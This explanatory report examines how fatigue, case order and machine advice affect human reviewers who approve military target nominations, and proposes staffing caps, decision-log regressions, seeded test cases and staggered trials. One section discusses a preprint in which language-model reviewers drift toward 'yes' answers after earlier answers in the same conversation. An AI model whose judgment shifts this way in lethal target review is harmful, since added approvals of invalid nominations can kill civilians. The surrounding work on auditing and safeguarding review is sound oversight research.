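If an army shortens shifts without hiring more people, each reviewer has less time per nomination. Ten people who share 1,000 nominations and work ten hours each can spend six minutes on each nomination, but only 3.6 minutes if they work six hours.

*Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan et al., 2020) reports a trial at six American intensive care units for children, which compared a traditional schedule for trainee doctors with one that limited shifts to 16 hours. The doctors made serious errors more often on the schedule with shorter shifts, 97.1 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 79.0. But they also looked after more patients at once, 8.8 on average instead of 6.7. When the researchers adjusted for this, the shorter shifts no longer appeared to increase errors.

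A doctor whose shift ends must also explain each patient's condition to a colleague, who may miss something. Target reviewers can avoid most of this problem by finishing their open file before they leave. If they can't, the next reviewer should restart the file rather than rely on a half-completed check.

Breaks have a smaller drawback. The English breast-screening readers were slower at the start of a session, so each restart added roughly two minutes in total. In most laboratory studies, breaks reduced the vigilance decrement, whether people chose them or had to take them.

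The readers' higher recall rate after a break mostly meant more false alarms. In target review, a temporary return to stricter judgement could still be worthwhile, because approving an invalid nomination can kill someone. Breaks might therefore help even reviewers who are not tired.

### A different order, or a minimum time

If scrutiny falls sharply during a session, two reviewers should not examine the same files last. The earlier pair of independent reviewers each let through 16 percent of invalid nominations when fresh and 50 percent later. Here, those rates apply to the first and second halves of a session.

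| | Invalid nominations that pass both reviewers, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Same order, first half | 2.6 |
| Same order, second half | 25 |
| Same order, whole session | 13.8 |
| Opposite orders, whole session | 8 |

In this example, reversing the second reviewer's order prevents about two in five of the wrong approvals with almost no extra effort. Reversal helps little if scrutiny hardly falls, which may be why it made no detectable difference in the English breast-screening trial. Giving each reviewer a random order would help less than opposite orders against a steady decline, but it would also keep the same preceding files from influencing both reviewers.

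A minimum time per nomination would rule out 20-second approvals, but it would not make anyone read the file. In Wolfe's experiments, people who had to answer more slowly still missed rare targets. The loan officers who chose to spend longer on an application were less influenced by the previous one, but a reviewer waiting for a button to unlock may look away.

The software could instead require reviewers to open particular evidence, such as a recent satellite image, before they approve. Reviewers should also have to give a reason whether they approve or reject, so that approval is not the easier choice. Neither measure seems to have been properly tested in target review.

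### A language model as an extra reviewer

A language model doesn't need rest, but if it judges many cases in one conversation, its earlier answers may influence later ones. The preprint *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested this on 12 models with 84,088 requests to judge whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy.

Each model judged every item up to ten times in a fresh conversation, and again after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions and answers. The earlier answers were 90 percent "no", 90 percent "yes" or evenly split. The model's most frequent answer changed in 15.3 percent of the comparisons, and in 29 percent of those about code. The effect was about twice as large for items the model had already answered inconsistently. Fifty earlier answers had no more effect than five, so the effect does not resemble fatigue that builds up.

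Temkit concludes that earlier answers moved the models about five percentage points toward "no", but the preprint's formula implies the opposite. The formula measures the change in the share of "no" answers after mostly negative or balanced answers, and the change in the share of "yes" answers after mostly positive ones.

| Earlier answers | Published result | What it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | "No" changed by −11.3 points | 11.3 points more "yes" |
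| Evenly divided | "No" changed by −10.1 points | 10.1 points more "yes" |
| Mostly "yes" | "Yes" changed by +5.3 points | 5.3 points more "yes" |

The five-point figure averages the three published results, mixing changes in "no" with changes in "yes". If the formula is correct, the models said "yes" more often after every kind of history, by about nine points on average. Temkit's examples are consistent with this reading. After ten mostly negative answers, one model went from always rejecting five borderline comments to always accepting them. The direction matters for a model that checks nominations, because a shift toward "yes" could mean more approvals.

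Temkit also had three smaller models judge 21 items in a single conversation, ordered from clearly acceptable through borderline to clearly unacceptable. The share of "no" answers rose from 7 percent near the start to 100 percent by position 14. The main text presents this as evidence that the models' own answers increasingly biased them.

But a model with no memory of earlier items would also say "no" more often toward the end, because that is where the bad items were. Temkit acknowledges this in an appendix. Comparing the answers to each item with those it got in a fresh conversation avoids the problem. This comparison showed no significant overall shift, although opposite shifts early and late could have cancelled out. There was also no significant trend along the sequence when good and bad items alternated. A better test would shuffle the items for every conversation and compare the answers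 to the same item in early and late positions.

Temkit's main advice is to start a new conversation for each item. This costs more, but it prevents earlier cases from influencing the model's judgment. No one can do the same for a human reviewer. Because each conversation covers only one item, the army would need a separate way to notice errors with a shared cause.

A fresh conversation does not make the model an independent reviewer. If it reads the same outdated database as the targeting software, it will probably repeat the software's mistakes, as could have happened with the school in Minab. It would be more useful if it had access to other sources and were told to look for reasons to reject the target. The human reviewer should decide before seeing the model's answer, since a second machine's approval could lead them to look less closely.

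### How many reviewers would 1,000 nominations need?

At 10 minutes each, 1,000 nominations take about 167 hours to review. If each reviewer works six hours a day, the army needs 28 reviewers to finish in one day. At 20 seconds each, the same nominations take 5.6 hours, so one person could review them in a shift.

| Time per nomination | Total time for 1,000 | People needed | Nominations per person in six hours |
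|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 | 1,080 |
| 2 minutes | 33 hours | 6 | 180 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 14 | 72 |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 28 | 36 |
| 30 minutes | 500 hours | 84 | 12 |

These are minimum numbers. An independent second review of every file would raise the number of people needed from 28 to 56. If the work continued seven days a week and each person worked five, reviewing each file once would require 40. Under the EU's baggage rule, an eight-hour shift would leave 5 hours and 20 minutes for looking at files, so 32 people would have to be on duty each day.

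No armed force appears to publish a cap on how many nominations one reviewer may decide. Internal rules may exist, but outsiders cannot check whether they do or whether anyone follows them.

A cap on numbers alone would not guarantee careful work. With a limit of 100 nominations per person, ten reviewers could finish all 1,000 in 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. A rule modelled on the one for cervical slides would set both a maximum number and a minimum period, such as at most 36 nominations over at least six hours. This example assumes 10 minutes per nomination, and an army would have to find out how long its own checks take.

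An army that sets a cap would also have to decide what happens to the nominations that nobody has time to review. They should wait or expire, because a cap achieves nothing if the software passes them on unchecked. Maven can reportedly process 5,000 targets a day. Reviewing that many nominations at 10 minutes each would require 139 reviewers. An army with only 28 would have to leave four in five undecided each day.

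## How can order and fatigue effects be found in decision logs?

Targeting software can log every decision, so an army could find out whether its reviewers' decisions shift with case order or fatigue. But a list of approvals and rejections alone can be explained in many ways, as the dispute over the Israeli parole rulings showed. The conclusions an analyst can draw depend on what the software records, how nominations reach the reviewers, and whether the queue contains cases with known answers.

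### What a log should contain

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Reviewer, under a code instead of a name | Comparing reviewers with themselves, not with stricter or more lenient colleagues |
| Assignment rule and position in the queue | Checking whether chance decided who got each file, and when |
| Times when the reviewer opened, put off and decided the file | Measuring pace and noticing difficult files that moved to a later session |
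| Start and end of shifts and breaks | Telling rest from other work |
| Evidence viewed | Noticing checks that a reviewer has stopped making |
| Machine score and software version | Telling a change in the nominations from a change in the reviewer |
| Decision and reason | Measuring drift, and which flaws reviewers still notice |
| Later verdict on the nomination | Telling right decisions from wrong ones |

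Log fields that seem trivial are hard to reconstruct later. The Swedish nurses' phone service had no record of shifts or breaks, so Andersson and colleagues could only infer them.

The software can log which images and reports the reviewer opened and for how long. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) collected similar data in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*. Participants in their experiment had to uncover a luggage image with the mouse, so the researchers knew how much of it each person had exposed before deciding. An analyst can use the software's log to prove that a reviewer never opened a recent satellite image, but not that a reviewer who opened it looked carefully.

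The later verdict on whether a decision was correct is the hardest field to fill. If an army investigates only strikes that went wrong, it will check a few approvals and almost no rejections. An independent panel would have to re-examine a random sample of approvals and rejections.

### Why chance should decide the order

If nominations are randomly assigned to reviewers and reviewed in random order, early and late files are alike on average. An analyst who then finds a higher approval rate late in the session can rule out better files as the cause. Without random order, the analyst has to measure every way early and late files differ, and can never be sure they have found them all.

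Real queues are rarely in fully random order, but in two of the civilian studies the order was close enough to random to be useful. US asylum judges cannot choose their cases, but a wave of refugees from one war may still change the mix of cases over time. Such a wave affects every judge in a court, so Chen and colleagues controlled for the latest decisions of the court's other judges. In target review, an analyst could likewise use other reviewers' recent decisions to detect a run of poor nominations caused by an outdated map.

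If all reviewers start work at the same time, they will tire together, and adjusting for colleagues' decisions will remove some of the drift caused by fatigue along with the effect of changes in the files. The Swedish phone service avoided this problem because its shifts overlapped, so tired and rested nurses took calls from the same pool in the same hour. An army could stagger its shifts just to make this comparison possible.

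Reviewers can't leave urgent nominations to a random order. The software could sort all nominations into a few priority levels and shuffle them within each level, as long as the log records each nomination's level.

### The regression, term by term

Let A(t) be 1 if the reviewer approves nomination t and 0 if not, and let q(t) be a measure of the nomination's quality that does not come from the reviewer, such as a panel's rating. The analyst then estimates

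A(t) = b0 + b1 · position + b2 · A(t−1) + b3 · q(t−1) + b4 · q(t) + b5 · hour + b6 · features + b7 · reviewer + error

Each coefficient gives the change in the chance of approval when one term rises by one unit and the others stay the same.

- *Position* is the number of decisions since the last break. If b1 is 0.001, the chance of approval rises by 0.1 percentage points with each file, or 3.5 points between the first and the thirty-sixth. Minutes since the break could replace it, but the two rise together, so only a varying pace can show which one matters.
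- *The previous decision*, A(t−1), has a negative coefficient if reviewers avoid repeating themselves and a positive one if they tend to repeat.
- *The previous case's quality*, q(t−1), has a negative coefficient under contrast and a positive one under assimilation.
- *Quality, hour and features* account for differences between the files themselves. Features include the kind of target, the sources behind the nomination and the machine's score. The hour matters because different nominations may arrive at night.
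- *Reviewer* stands for each person's general readiness to approve.

The second and third terms together can help distinguish the gambler's fallacy from a contrast effect. Chen and colleagues found that, among asylum judges and loan officers, a very strong previous case made no further difference once they had accounted for the decision on it, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But a poor measure of case quality can hide a real contrast effect, and in the final version of their study Chen and colleagues say they cannot completely rule one out.

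Position may also matter more when files come quickly. An analyst can test this by adding a term that multiplies position by pace, as Buser and colleagues did in their four-month airport study. They report that detection fell over time only when the workload was high. The coefficient in their text is positive, which would mean the opposite, but it is probably missing a minus sign.

Their model also included the number of days since the study began, which proved necessary because screeners in both groups took longer over each image and sent more bags for a manual search as the four months went on. Without it, an analyst could mistake such a trend for an effect of something else that changed during those months. At that airport, differences between screeners accounted for 9.9 percent of the variation in detection, while time on task, workload, date and time of day together accounted for 1.8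 percent.

### How a careful reviewer can look biased

**Selective endings.** In the parole data, the way sessions ended may have left fewer grants among the last cases. The opposite can happen if people stop when they feel tired. Buser's screeners could stop before their 60 minutes were up, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. Images from the fiftieth minute therefore came from screeners who still felt fit, which may have hidden a decline. The cleanest remedy is to fix the length of each session beforehand and log any file that a reviewer puts off.

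**Reviewer averages.** An analyst has to account for differences in how often reviewers approve. Suppose one reviewer approves 95 percent of nominations and another 75 percent, and neither is influenced by the previous file. If the analyst pools their decisions, an approval is about 8 points more likely after an approval than after a rejection, because the earlier approval more likely came from the more lenient reviewer.

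The obvious solution is to compare each decision with the reviewer's own average, but this creates an error in the other direction. Suppose a reviewer approves nine of ten files, and the order is random. After any of the approvals, eight of the other nine decisions are approvals, or 89 percent. After the rejection, all nine are. The reviewer seems to avoid repeating approvals only because the average already contains the previous decision. In a series of n decisions, the false gap is

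−1 / (n − 1)

| Decisions in the series | False gap after an approval |
|---|---|
| 6 | −20 points |
| 10 | −11 points |
| 36 | −2.9 points |
| 100 | −1.0 point |
| 1,000 | −0.1 points |

An unbiased reviewer with 36 decisions would look almost as biased as the less extreme asylum judges, whose gap was 3.3 points for similar cases on the same day. In their main estimates, Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the full averages for judges and loan officers with recent decisions and an average that excluded the current decision. For loan officers, this average came from other sessions. An army with months of data can do the same, but an average from only a few sessions measures a reviewer's leniency poorly and will leave some of the first error in place.

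**Wrongly grouped files.** Asylum courts usually decide a family's cases together, so researchers count a family as one case. But if they identify families partly by their identical decisions, relatives with consecutive cases and different outcomes will count as two cases, and the data will contain too many reversals. Chen and colleagues reduced this risk by also requiring the same lawyer and similar hearing times, and they found the effect between applicants of different nationalities, who are almost never related. Software that merges nominations for the same building should ignore the reviewer's decisions on them.

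**Decisions that resemble each other.** A thousand decisions by ten reviewers contain less information than a thousand decisions by a thousand reviewers, because each person has habits. If every reviewer contributes m decisions and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is r, the analyst should divide the number of decisions by

1 + (m − 1) · r

Andersson and colleagues planned their study assuming 150 nurses with ten calls each and a correlation of 0.05 between calls handled by the same nurse. With that correlation, the number of calls must be divided by 1.45 to get the effective sample size, so 1,500 calls provide only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

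Trying many analyses on the same log can produce false discoveries. An analyst can measure tiredness in decisions or minutes, count a pause as a break after 8 minutes or 20, and keep or leave out the first three files. With 20 independent tests at the usual 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false discovery is 64 percent. Andersson and colleagues admit that some of their cut-offs were arbitrary, but they fixed them before they saw the new calls, so they could not choose them to fit the results. An army could let its analysts explore one month of the log, write down a single plan, and test it on another month that someone else has kept from them.

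### Checks that should find nothing

Reviewers cannot react to a case they have not seen, so the analyst can check the result by rerunning the regression with the next case's quality, q(t+1), in place of the previous case's, q(t−1). If the next case's quality predicts the decision, similar cases are probably arriving together, and the apparent effect of the previous case may have the same cause. The check does not work if reviewers can go back and change their answers, as the German grant interviewers could.

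The second check is to shuffle the log. The analyst keeps each decision attached to its file, puts the files of each session in random order, and recalculates the effect, repeating both steps a thousand times. On average, the shuffled logs should show no effect. If they show an average gap of −2.9 points in sessions of 36 decisions, the analyst has made the mistake with reviewer averages. If they average zero and the effect in the real log is further from zero than in nearly all of them, the order was related to the decisions in some way.

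But shuffling also breaks up any sorting in the queue, so a reviewer who judged every file perfectly would fail this test if the software had put the strongest nominations first. The analyst therefore also needs a simulated reviewer, like the tireless judge that Glöckner simulated for the parole data. It works through the real files in their real order, with the same rules for ending a session, and judges each file on its merits by a constant criterion, so any trend in its decisions comes from the queue or the stopping rule.

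The analyst should then add a known drift to the simulation, such as five points per session. If the regression does not recover roughly five points, finding no drift in the real log is weak evidence that there was none.

### What approval rates and decision times leave open

Even a perfect regression on approvals cannot show whether decisions got better or worse. Suppose 10 of every 100 nominations are invalid, and a reviewer starts the week by rejecting those 10 along with 10 valid ones. By Friday, the approval rate has risen from 80 to 90 percent. The reviewer may have stopped rejecting valid nominations, which would be an improvement, or may still be rejecting 10 valid ones while approving all the invalid ones. In both cases, the log contains 90 approvals and 10 rejections per 100 nominations.

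Decision times are no easier to interpret. A tired reviewer may read less and finish sooner, or may need longer to take in the same page. Andersson and colleagues considered both equally plausible for their nurses and did not predict a direction. Reviewers may also get faster with practice, and the English breast-screening readers sped up without clearly missing more cancers. Some recorded times, such as the waiting time in the study of AI-written code, don't measure how long the reviewer worked.

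### Test cases in the queue

To create cases with known right answers, airport X-ray machines insert pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs into pictures of real passengers' bags, a method called *threat image projection*. The screener learns straight away whether the item was a test, and the system records whether the screener found it. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum score have to retrain and pass a test before working again.

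A *seeded case* in target review would be a nomination with a known answer, placed among the real ones. The software would insert each one at a random position and vary that position between reviewers, so that early and late seeded cases are equally hard. In the airport study by Buser and colleagues, about 2.2 percent of the images contained a projected threat (287 of 13,073 for the average screener in the group with longer sessions).

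With invalid seeded nominations, the army can measure only the share of invalid nominations that the reviewer rejects (H). To separate sensitivity (d′) from the criterion (c), it also needs the share of valid nominations that the reviewer rejects (F). *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes of a screener's decision, two for bags with a threat and two for harmless ones. The airport study could reliably count only the outcomes for bags with a threat, because its log recorded which bags the screeners had sent for a manual search but not whether those bags contained something forbidden.

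The missing number can change the conclusion completely. Suppose reviewers reject 80 percent of seeded invalid nominations early in a session and 70 percent late in it:

| | Invalid rejected (H) | Valid rejected (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Late, if only the criterion rose | 70% | 5.5% | 2.12 | 0.54 |
| Late, if only sensitivity fell | 70% | 16.7% | 1.49 | 0.22 |

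Instructions or a different balance of rewards might correct the higher criterion. To address the loss of sensitivity, the army would have to try rest, a different pace or better information. It can measure F by seeding valid nominations or by having a panel re-examine a random sample of ordinary ones.

Seeded cases are useful only if reviewers cannot tell them from real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners at a European airport rate 600 projected images. The screeners judged that 34 percent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 percent for items projected into an open tray and 8 percent for items projected into a bag. Screeners at this airport found 88 percent of projected threats, but they may find a smaller share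 of real ones if they caught some of the projected threats by noticing that they were fake.

A targeting unit could build its seeded files from real nominations that later proved invalid, such as a house that had changed hands or a phone with a new owner. Blatant errors would be easier to write, but reviewers who catch those may still miss subtle ones. The unit could also ask reviewers at the end of a session to guess which files were tests. If they guess well, their scores can't be used to judge how they review real nominations.

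Buser and colleagues found in the laboratory that the share of threats affects the criterion, so seeding also changes the work it measures. Raising that share is one of the purposes of projection at airports, where real bombs are extremely rare. In a queue with 10 percent invalid nominations, replacing 2 percent of the files with invalid seeded ones raises the share only to 11.8 percent. The army should still keep the seeding rate constant through the session, because changing it may cause the shift the army is looking for.

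### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose an army wants to detect a fall in the share of invalid nominations caught from p1 to p2. It accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm in either direction and wants an 80 percent chance of noticing a real fall. If the cases are independent, the number of seeded invalid nominations it needs in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

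The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance. For a fall from 80 to 70 percent,

n = 7.84 · (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

At a seeding rate of 2 percent, 290 seeded nominations require 14,500 reviews per period.

| Fall in the share caught | Seeded invalid nominations per period | Reviews per period at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | about 80 | 4,000 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 14,500 |
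| 80% to 75% | 1,090 | 54,500 |

If the two periods are the first and second halves of a session, the army needs 29,000 reviews in total. A team of 28 people who each review 36 nominations a day would take about a month, and one reviewer would take more than 800 working days. With seeded cases, the army can therefore detect that a team gets worse during its sessions much sooner than it can detect this in a particular officer.

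Decisions by the same reviewer are not fully independent, so more seeded cases are needed if different people work in the two periods. With ten seeded cases per person and the correlation that Andersson and colleagues assumed, the number rises from 290 to about 420. If the same reviewers work in both periods, most of this increase disappears, because each reviewer's decisions can be compared across the two periods.

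With a higher seeding rate, the army would get an answer sooner. At 5 percent, it would need 5,800 reviews per period, but reviewers would spend one-twentieth of their time on files with no operational importance.

### Keeping test cases away from weapons

At the airport in Buser's study, staff rescreened every bag whose image had contained a projected threat. A mistake in this procedure delays a passenger by a few minutes, but a targeting system that treated an approved seeded test nomination as a real target could kill someone. It must therefore be impossible for these nominations to reach a weapon.

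A hidden label on a test case is too weak a safeguard, because software can lose the label when it copies data between systems. The next stage should accept only nominations on a separate list that never includes test cases, and should accept nothing if that list fails. A test case can also show the reviewer a location on a map without containing coordinates that a weapon could use. Someone outside the review team should regularly try to get test cases past these safeguards.

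Seeded valid nominations need the same protection, since an approved one may describe a real person or building. An army that cannot guarantee the separation should use test cases only in exercises, on a system with no connection to the firing units, even though reviewers may behave differently there.

Reviewers also need a rule for files they suspect are tests. A reviewer who assumes a file is a test might treat it as a game, so reviewers have to treat every nomination as real until the system identifies it as a test.

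### Isolating the effect of repeated exposure

Seeded cases can show that reviewers catch fewer invalid nominations after six months, but not that working with the software caused the decline, because the war, the rules and the staff may also have changed in that time. Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that separate the influence of repeated exposure from everything else. Each compares the same decision under different histories.

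Here the outcome is the share of invalid nominations that reviewers reject, and the figures are invented:

| What the reviewer has seen | Invalid nominations rejected |
|---|---|
| Never the machine's conclusion | 80% |
| The machine's conclusion for the first time, on this file | 76% |
| The machine's conclusion on every file so far, including this one | 64% |
| The machine's conclusion on every file until now, but not on this one | 72% |

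- The *immediate effect* is what the first exposure does: 76 − 80 = −4 points.
- The *habituation effect* is what the long history adds: 64 − 76 = −12 points.
- The *global effect* compares constant use with no use at all: 64 − 80 = −16 points. It always equals the sum of the immediate and habituation effects.
- The *skilling effect* is what remains when the machine's conclusion disappears: 72 − 80 = −8 points. A negative value means that reviewers have become worse at the work without help.

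An army that knew only the global effect might redesign the screen, even though habituation caused three-quarters of the damage. Wang and Baiocchi suggest two remedies for advice that helps at first but becomes less useful with repeated exposure: regular extra training, or showing the advice only on cases where people are likely to benefit from it.

To measure all four effects, they propose a trial in which some people start using the advice at different times and others stop at different times. With four periods, it needs eight groups:

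| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Never | None | None | None | None |
| Starts in 2 | None | Advice | Advice | Advice |
| Starts in 3 | None | None | Advice | Advice |
| Starts in 4 | None | None | None | Advice |
| Stops in 2 | Advice | None | None | None |
| Stops in 3 | Advice | Advice | None | None |
| Stops in 4 | Advice | Advice | Advice | None |

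In period 3, two groups have had advice throughout ("always" and "stops in 4") and two have never had it ("never" and "starts in 4"). The difference between these pairs gives the global effect. Comparing the group that starts in period 3 with the people who have never had advice gives the immediate effect, and comparing it with those who have always had advice gives the habituation effect. The group that stops in period 3 gives the skilling effect. All the groups work in the same period, so a change in the war or the rules affects them equally.

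In Wang and Baiocchi's model, each person makes one decision per period. If a period lasted a month, reviewers would get used to the software during that time, so the analyst should measure the immediate effect on the first few files after the switch.

A simpler trial would decide at random for each file whether the reviewer sees the advice. But then everyone gets partly used to it, and the comparison no longer shows what constant use does. Suppose the advice is right 90 percent of the time, reviewers see it on half their files, and constant use would eventually make them agree with it 20 points more often. In the long run, by Wang and Baiocchi's formula, this trial would understate the global effect on the share of correct decisions by

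(1 − 0.5) · (2 · 0.9 − 1) · 0.2 = 0.08, or 8 points

In this example, habituation raises the share of correct decisions because the reviewer agrees more often with a machine that is usually right. The reviewer also approves more of the machine's mistakes. People running trials of targeting software should therefore report decisions on valid and invalid nominations separately.

The staggered trial's main drawback is that it needs many participants. Eight people could fill the eight groups, but differences between them would hide most effects. In simulations where people agreed with the machine more over time, the staggered design estimated the global effect more accurately than the simpler one only with more than about 175 participants if repeated exposure had a strong influence, or more than about 3,700 if the influence was weak. The simpler trial cannot measure the other three effects without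 further assumptions, however many people take part.

A smaller design can answer part of the question. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) describes an experiment in which novices learned to diagnose lung cancer. They were randomly assigned to train with or without an AI's help, and separately to do the task that followed with or without it, which made four groups. The group with help only in training shows what effect remains once the help is gone, and the group with help only in the task shows how the help affects newcomers. Target reviewers could go through the same two phases in an exercise.

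Several conditions would be hard to meet in a working unit. Reviewers who share a room will talk about the software, so researchers may have to randomly assign whole teams, which requires even more people. The software must also stay the same during the trial.

"No advice" is harder to define in target review, where every nomination comes from a machine. The unit could mix machine nominations with files from analysts, and hide the source and the machine's score from some reviewers. Those reviewers would examine the same evidence without knowing whether a machine had nominated the target.
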